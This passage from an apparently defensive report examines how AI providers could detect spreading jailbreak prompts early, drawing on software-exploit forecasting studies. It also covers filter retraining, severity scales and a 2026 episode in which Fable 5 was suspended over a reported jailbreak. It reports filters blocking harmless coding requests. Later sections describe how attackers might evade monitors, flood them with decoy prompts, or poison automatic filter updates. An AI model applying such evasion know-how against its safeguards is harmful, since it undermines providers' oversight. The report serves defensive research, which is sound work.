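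Active monitoring could in principle flag a jailbreak the first time it works, before anyone has shared it, which could give more lead time than any method that counts posts. If the monitor catches 81.5% of attempts and its chance of catching each one is independent, it would flag about 97% of jailbreaks within two uses. But the chances aren't fully independent, because some exploits nearly filled the test model's input limit, and the monitor would probably miss these every time.

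False flags are the main obstacle. If 1% of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged, a provider that receives ten million of them a day would get 100,000 false flags. The provider could group the flagged exploits into families and first check those that come from many accounts, because a shared jailbreak will recur and an accidental flag on one person's unusual message probably won't. Burst detection might work better on flagged prompts than on public posts, but Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

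Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test a detector that judges a series of prompts together. It raises an alarm when none of the attack methods it knows can explain the latest prompts. For each prompt x and known method k, it calculates p_k(x), which is roughly the share of stored examples of that method that are at least as unusual for the method as x is. It then calculates:

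C = the minimum over k of (1/10) Σ −ln p_k(x)

The sum covers the last ten prompts. If they come from a known method, the average for that method is usually about 1. If each prompt is more unusual than 95% of a method's examples, the average is at least about 3. The detector raises an alarm when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

In the tests, each series had 1,000 prompts and switched to an unfamiliar method halfway through. The detector caught 46% of these switches. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole series, like CUSUM, caught 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that used a single known method throughout. Across the 11 methods tested, the detection rate depended almost entirely on how different the new method was from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98).

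Qian and colleagues' detector would therefore probably miss a slightly edited version of an old jailbreak, even if thousands of people were using that version. They also built every test series of prompts entirely from benchmark attacks, whereas a provider has to find a few attacks among a vast number of ordinary requests. Their tests show that a provider can sometimes notice a new kind of attack from a short series of prompts, but not how many days' warning this would give.

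### Warnings of software exploits

A disclosed software flaw usually gets an identifier called a CVE number. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, and companies want to know which ones so they can install the most urgent patches first. Code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit.

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tested whether Twitter could provide early warning. They collected 287,717 tweets containing CVE numbers between February 2014 and January 2015. The tweets covered 5,865 newly disclosed flaws, of which 77 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited in real attacks. The researchers trained a classifier on the words in the tweets, statistics about the tweets and their authors, and information from public databases.

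Lead time was the gap between the classifier's first alarm and the date when the security company Symantec first had a signature that let its software recognise the attack. The first tweet about an exploited flaw appeared a median of ten days before that date, but it usually contained too little information for a reliable alarm. At a precision of 45%, the median lead time was two days. In about 20% of cases, early warning was impossible because the first tweet came after the signature.

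A precision of 45% is about 35 times what random guessing would achieve. The standard severity score for software flaws never got above 9%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since Symantec didn't cover all software equally well.

Lowering the classifier's precision generally gave little extra warning. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, was an exception. The classifier flagged it three hours after the first tweet when precision was 45%, and within ten minutes when precision was about 25%. But Heartbleed attracted more than 25,000 tweets, while the median flaw had 14. Most jailbreak prompt families are closer to that median.

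Sabottke and colleagues also simulated attempts to mislead the classifier. A million fake tweets with random CVE numbers and security terms didn't push its precision below 50%. More than 300,000 tweets from fake accounts that imitated real users cut precision to about 20%. At the time, 15,000 basic Twitter accounts cost less than $300, though realistic ones would have cost more. Using only tweets from the most informative 20% of users gave the classifier some protection without making it less accurate.

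Other studies report much longer lead times, but they measure how early people discuss software flaws on social media before the flaws appear in the US National Vulnerability Database. McCoy (2019), in *Summary of "Mentions of Security Vulnerabilities on Reddit, Twitter and GitHub"*, describes a study by Horawalavithana and colleagues of posts from March 2016 to August 2017. Of the 10,209 flaws discussed on Twitter, people mentioned 17% (about 1,700) before they appeared in the database. On Reddit, the figure was 51% of 460 flaws (235). PNNL (2020), a US government laboratory, found that a quarter of discussions of software flaws from 2015 to 2017 appeared on social media before the flaws reached the database, with an average gap of nearly 90 days.

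A warning 90 days before a database entry is not necessarily 90 days before an attack, because the database may be slow to list a flaw that its discoverer has already announced. Sabottke and colleagues used disclosure dates from a different database and found that people had tweeted about only 47 of the 5,865 flaws (0.8%) before disclosure. Eleven of those 47 cases were typing errors in the CVE numbers. The studies cover different years, so the choice of date may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly has a large effect on how early a warning seems.

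Horawalavithana and colleagues also used posts on Twitter and Reddit to forecast activity on GitHub, where people publish both patches and exploits. They trained their models on data from January to May 2017 and tested them on data from August. The forecasts followed the growth of the most active GitHub repository well for about a week, then became less accurate. This result is encouraging for monitoring several platforms at once, though copying a GitHub repository isn't the same as carrying out an attack.

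*Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) shows how hard it is to forecast from little data. The researchers tried to predict future sightings of a flaw, which include discussions, published exploits and detected attacks. With 10–15 days of counts, a standard time-series model sometimes predicted a negative number of sightings, and its margins of error could span several orders of magnitude. Such models usually need 50–100 observations. Poisson models were steadier, especially with weekly counts, but when the researchers withheld the most recent data on a flaw, one still overestimated later sightings.

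Weekly counts are poorly suited to a warning system because a jailbreak can become popular before the second count arrives. For short records, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest checking whether recent counts are rising or falling and then fitting a growth or decay curve, but they don't measure lead time.

Spreading jailbreak prompts could be harder to detect than software flaws because they have no equivalent of a CVE number, which identifies a flaw however people describe it. A monitor has to group edited copies of a prompt by their text. But prompts could be easier to check, because a copied prompt contains everything needed to test it, while a tweet about a flaw may contain no working exploit. A jailbreak monitor might achieve better precision than 45% by testing prompts before raising an alarm, but there is no similar reason to expect more than two days' warning.

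### How to test a warning system fairly

A fair test would replay dated posts in the order a monitor could have seen them and record when the detector raised each alarm. In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) point out that several earlier studies instead split their data into training and test sets at random, mixing past and future cases, so the classifiers could learn from events that hadn't happened yet. Sabottke and colleagues did this too, so their two-day lead time may be too optimistic. They acknowledged the problem but couldn't easily avoid it with only one year of data.

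Researchers disagree about how much this mixing matters. de Sousa, de Faria and Miani (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors*, repeated the comparison with tweets from 2015 to 2018 and concluded that the differences in performance may have other causes. But they found that classifiers trained and tested within a single year did better than those trained on earlier years. The lower performance of the classifiers trained on earlier years is the relevant result for a monitor, which can only train on past data. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, a 2026 paper on ranking software flaws, likewise notes that prediction at the time of disclosure is harder than retrospective scores suggest.

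Grouping jailbreak prompts into families can also leak future information into the test. Suppose two early prompts look unrelated, and a third, posted a month later, resembles both. An algorithm that groups the full record may put all three in one family, so the detector would count two prompts in that family before the third was posted. A monitor at the time would have seen two families with one prompt each. The test therefore has to regroup the prompts for each day of the replay, using only those posted by then.

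The archive can be misleading because it may lack posts that people or platforms later deleted. De Sousa and colleagues searched for old tweets and found 44,570 from four years, whereas Sabottke and colleagues had collected more than six times as many in one year by recording them live. De Sousa and colleagues think deleted tweets and accounts may explain the difference. Platforms have a particular reason to delete jailbreak prompts, so a test should use posts saved as they appeared.

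The researchers also have to define the event before they see the results. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012), for example, presents a method for predicting how bloggers will react to an incident. It first defines an "alarming" reaction, then trains a classifier on past events labelled by that definition. For jailbreaks, the event could be use by the thousandth account. Outsiders without the provider's records could instead use the hundredth account to post the prompt, but the test would then measure only how well early posts predict later ones.

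Sometimes the event has already happened when the monitor first sees the prompt. Bullough and colleagues recommend removing such cases because they can't be predicted. That makes sense when judging a forecasting model, but an evaluation of the whole warning system should count them as failures, because the monitor may have been watching the wrong places.

The reported lead time also depends on how researchers treat missed families. Suppose eight prompt families become widely used during a test. The detector raises alarms for six of them, with lead times of 14, 10, 6, 3, 1 and −2 days, and misses the other two. The median for the six is 4.5 days, but if the two missed families rank below the rest, the median for all eight is two days. If the provider needs three days to respond, the useful result is that the detector gave enough warning for four of the eight families. Researchers should report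 this alongside the precision and the number of alarms per week, because a detector can achieve long lead times by raising alarms about everything.

Bullough and colleagues also recommend comparing any new method with the next best alternative. For jailbreaks, that is probably a person who checks a short list of known accounts and prompt collections and tests any new prompts. Shen and colleagues found a small group of accounts that kept sharing jailbreak prompts for months, so checking such a list could be hard to outperform.

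The researchers would have to draw up the list using only earlier data. Sabottke and colleagues ranked Twitter users partly by how many of the exploited flaws they had mentioned, which a monitor can know only afterwards. *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019) also identifies reliable accounts in retrospect. For a fair comparison, researchers would choose accounts by their record in one year and test them in the next.

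Both methods should get the same number of checks, such as ten prompts a week. If the detector and the list each give timely warning of five families out of eight, but only three of those families are caught by both, using the two together would catch seven. The detector would then be worth running even though, on its own, it did no better than the list.

The dated prompts from 2023 could be used for a first test, but they would need some preparation. Piet and colleagues checked the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in that collection and found that only about 35% were general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-play stories, each written for a single purpose.

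The test would also be very small, because only about a dozen of the families in the 2023 collection reached nine prompts. Using half of these to choose the detector's settings would leave about six for testing it. If the detector caught five of six, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval). A more precise estimate would require several years of posts saved as they appeared, along with a provider's records of when people began using each prompt.

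## What happens after an alarm

A warning prevents harm only if the provider blocks the jailbreak prompt sooner because of it. Suppose people use a prompt 100 times on the first day and its use doubles daily. The provider would normally notice it on day 8 and needs three days to block it, so people have used it 204,700 times by the end of day 11. If an alarm on day 5 lets the provider block it by the end of day 8, the total is 25,500, which is 88% lower. If use stays at 100 a day, the same three days of warning reduce the total only from 1,100 to 800.

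The warning is useless if the provider has already found the prompt in its own traffic. It is of little use for an open-weight model, because the developer can't update copies that people have downloaded. Even a quick fix comes too late when a single answer can do serious damage. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that responding after the fact works better when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges.

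### Reproducing and rating the prompt

The provider first runs the prompt on its current models with several harmful requests, as active monitoring does automatically. It has to repeat each test because a model may answer the same request differently each time. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five tests in a row. The provider should also try the same requests on weaker models to see whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything new.

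That comparison counts most in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The assessor adds up four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can then raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak lets attackers do no more than their existing tools do, the assessor stops scoring and assigns level 0, however many people know about the jailbreak.

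One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a different formula, with a maximum score of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

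BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms cover how easily the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that affects one vendor in five and one model in five, and has the maximum score on the other two terms, scores 6.8. The formula has no term for how many people have the prompt or what an attacker could do without it.

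The industry may settle on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed one in November 2026. The proposed scale resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

### Updating the filter

Once the provider has confirmed that a jailbreak is worth blocking, it can train a filter on that jailbreak. Peng and colleagues tested how well this works with very few examples, using six types of attack against three models, including GPT-4o. A filter screened the prompts sent to each model. For each type of attack, they gave the defence one successful jailbreak, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones, and trained the filter on these texts and harmless requests.

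Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which the filter hadn't seen, by 93.6%.

Without the generated examples, the retrained filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both kinds, and with the full set it let through about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less than adding the examples did. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which blocked the original attacks well but did much worse on altered ones. A provider that blocks a shared prompt by matching its wording should expect the same problem.

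These results are from 2024, on models that are now old. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's output, and they didn't measure how long that would take. The 2025 study of JailbreakChat prompts tested repeated updates, using weekly self-training over many months.

In 2026, Anthropic said that the filter it trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5, a model in public use, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique.

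### Wrongly blocked users and edited versions

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues found only a small increase with their retrained filter. But they trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection, so it might block more harmless requests from other sources.

Anthropic's new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, to reduce the disruption. Anthropic can also loosen a filter later. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives.

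The provider then has to watch for edited versions. Small edits can make a blocked prompt work again, so a fall in successful uses may last only until somebody posts a new version. The monitor can lower the alarm threshold for that prompt family for a few weeks and test each new version as it appears. The provider can also use the generated variations that trained the filter to find which kinds of edit still get through, without waiting for users to make them.

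### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners only. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House about ways around Fable 5's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

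At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

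Anthropic disputed the severity the same day. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases.

In its later account, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This supports its view that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic's list of uses, published in July, puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's filters are supposed to block. So the filters apparently failed to block something they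 were meant to, even if the failure did little harm.

The government has published less of its reasoning, and Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns and said it had damaged the government's trust. The dispute was therefore partly about how Anthropic had responded to the report.

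A group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the directive, arguing that it could help US adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

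According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Since that judgement covered the old safeguards too, it is hard to tell how much the new filter contributed to the government's decision.

The controls were lifted 18 days after the directive. Anthropic hasn't said how long it took to train the filter, and some of the 18 days went on talks and testing, so the figure is a poor estimate of how fast a provider can respond. Still, it is much longer than the median of two days' warning that Twitter gave for software exploits in 2014.

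### Severity and popularity

A count of public posts would almost certainly not have warned anyone about the technique that led to the directive. Amazon's researchers found the technique, and Amazon's chief executive took the concern to the White House. No source describes copies of it spreading in public beforehand.

The monitor might well have detected a burst of posts that week about Pliny the Liberator's alleged jailbreak, or about the release in general. An alarm about either would have come at the right time but directed the provider to the wrong prompt. A test of lead time could easily count such an alarm as a success.

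As far as anyone knows, the technique with the largest consequences was not popular, and by Anthropic's account it wasn't severe either. The decision depended on who reported the technique and how officials judged the risk, neither of which a burst detector measures.

Popularity still matters when a provider decides what to fix first. Suppose each step on the severity scale means five times as much harm per use. Ten uses of a level 4 jailbreak then do as much harm as 250 uses of a level 2 jailbreak. If the forecasts are 10 uses for the level 4 jailbreak and 5,000 for the level 2 jailbreak, the provider should deal with the level 2 jailbreak first, even though ranking by severity alone would put it second.

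Severity scores may also be poor at predicting what attackers will use, as the standard score for software flaws was in the Twitter study. Nobody has tested the new jailbreak scales for this, but counting copies of a prompt could add information the scales lack.

Anthropic's plans rely mainly on people reporting jailbreaks. It is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock, and it has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It intends to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A public monitor would help such a team if it found prompts that nobody had reported.

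### When an alert advertises the prompt

Potential attackers who read a public alert learn which prompt to look for. Suppose 40 people are using a prompt when a monitor publishes an alert that 20,000 people read. If 1% of those readers find the prompt and try it, the number of users rises to 240. This effect doesn't seem to have been measured for jailbreaks, but organisations plan for the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review all its material before publication because work on AI and cyber threats can create information hazards.

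Leaving out the prompt's text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The name of a prompt family or the forum where it appeared may be enough for someone to find a copy. Even a short description can help them. Anthropic publicly summarised the Fable 5 technique on 12 June, presumably because it considered the technique harmless.

It is safer to send the text privately to the companies whose models it affects, and to publish an alert, if at all, only after they have updated their filters. Companies have begun building ways to do this. The Frontier Model Forum issued a report on information sharing and incident response in May 2026. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate and respond to jailbreaks. Without a common method,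 a company that receives a warning from a rival can't easily tell whether to update its filters or recall the model.

Private reporting doesn't work reliably yet. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* says that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team. It describes having to go through personal contacts at the companies, which most researchers can't do. It also says that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a closed one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. Private reporting also prevents outsiders from checking whether a provider acted on a warning.

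### Driving people into private groups

If a provider blocks every prompt within hours after it appears on a forum, the forum's members will soon guess that someone is watching. They may then move to a private group, where the monitor can't count copies of new prompts.

No study has measured whether people leave a forum because they know it is monitored, and the existing evidence is indirect. The people on Discord who asked others not to repost their prompts were already worried about detection. Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak moved to Discord, but only after Reddit had closed their forum, so their move doesn't show what monitoring alone would do. Many people who post for recognition would probably stay, because a private group gives them a smaller audience.

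A monitor can make its presence less obvious by not naming its sources and by leaving individual members alone. Delaying a filter update to stay less noticeable would be hard to justify, since people would keep using the jailbreak in the meantime. Rewards can also keep prompts from disappearing, and Peng and colleagues recommend bounty programmes because they encourage people to disclose jailbreaks early. But according to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so it offers little incentive to someone who could sell a working jailbreak instead. The provider's own records remain useful wherever people share a prompt.

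### Flooding the monitor

Attackers can also flood a monitor with false alarms to hide a real one. There is no documented case of this with jailbreak prompts, but the simulated attack on the Twitter exploit detector suggests the threat is credible. Flood-resistant detectors help, and automated testing removes fake prompts that don't work.

Testing is less useful against someone who floods the monitor with prompts that do work but unlock only harmless or widely available answers. These pass the first test, so the provider has to rate their severity before dismissing them. If software runs the first test in a minute but a person needs half an hour for the rating, 100 such prompts take up 50 hours of staff time. The provider can reduce this work by rating one example from each family, and by having software compare the answers with those of weaker models before a person looks at them.

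Attackers could also exploit automatic filter updates by posting harmless text that resembles a jailbreak, hoping the provider will train its filter to block it. With a method like the one from 2024, one mistaken example could lead to 1,000 more, and the filter might start refusing ordinary users who write in a similar style. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it, though they didn't test this. A provider can protect itself by training only on prompts that have drawn harmful answers in its own tests, and by running each new filter on recent harmless requests before deploying it.
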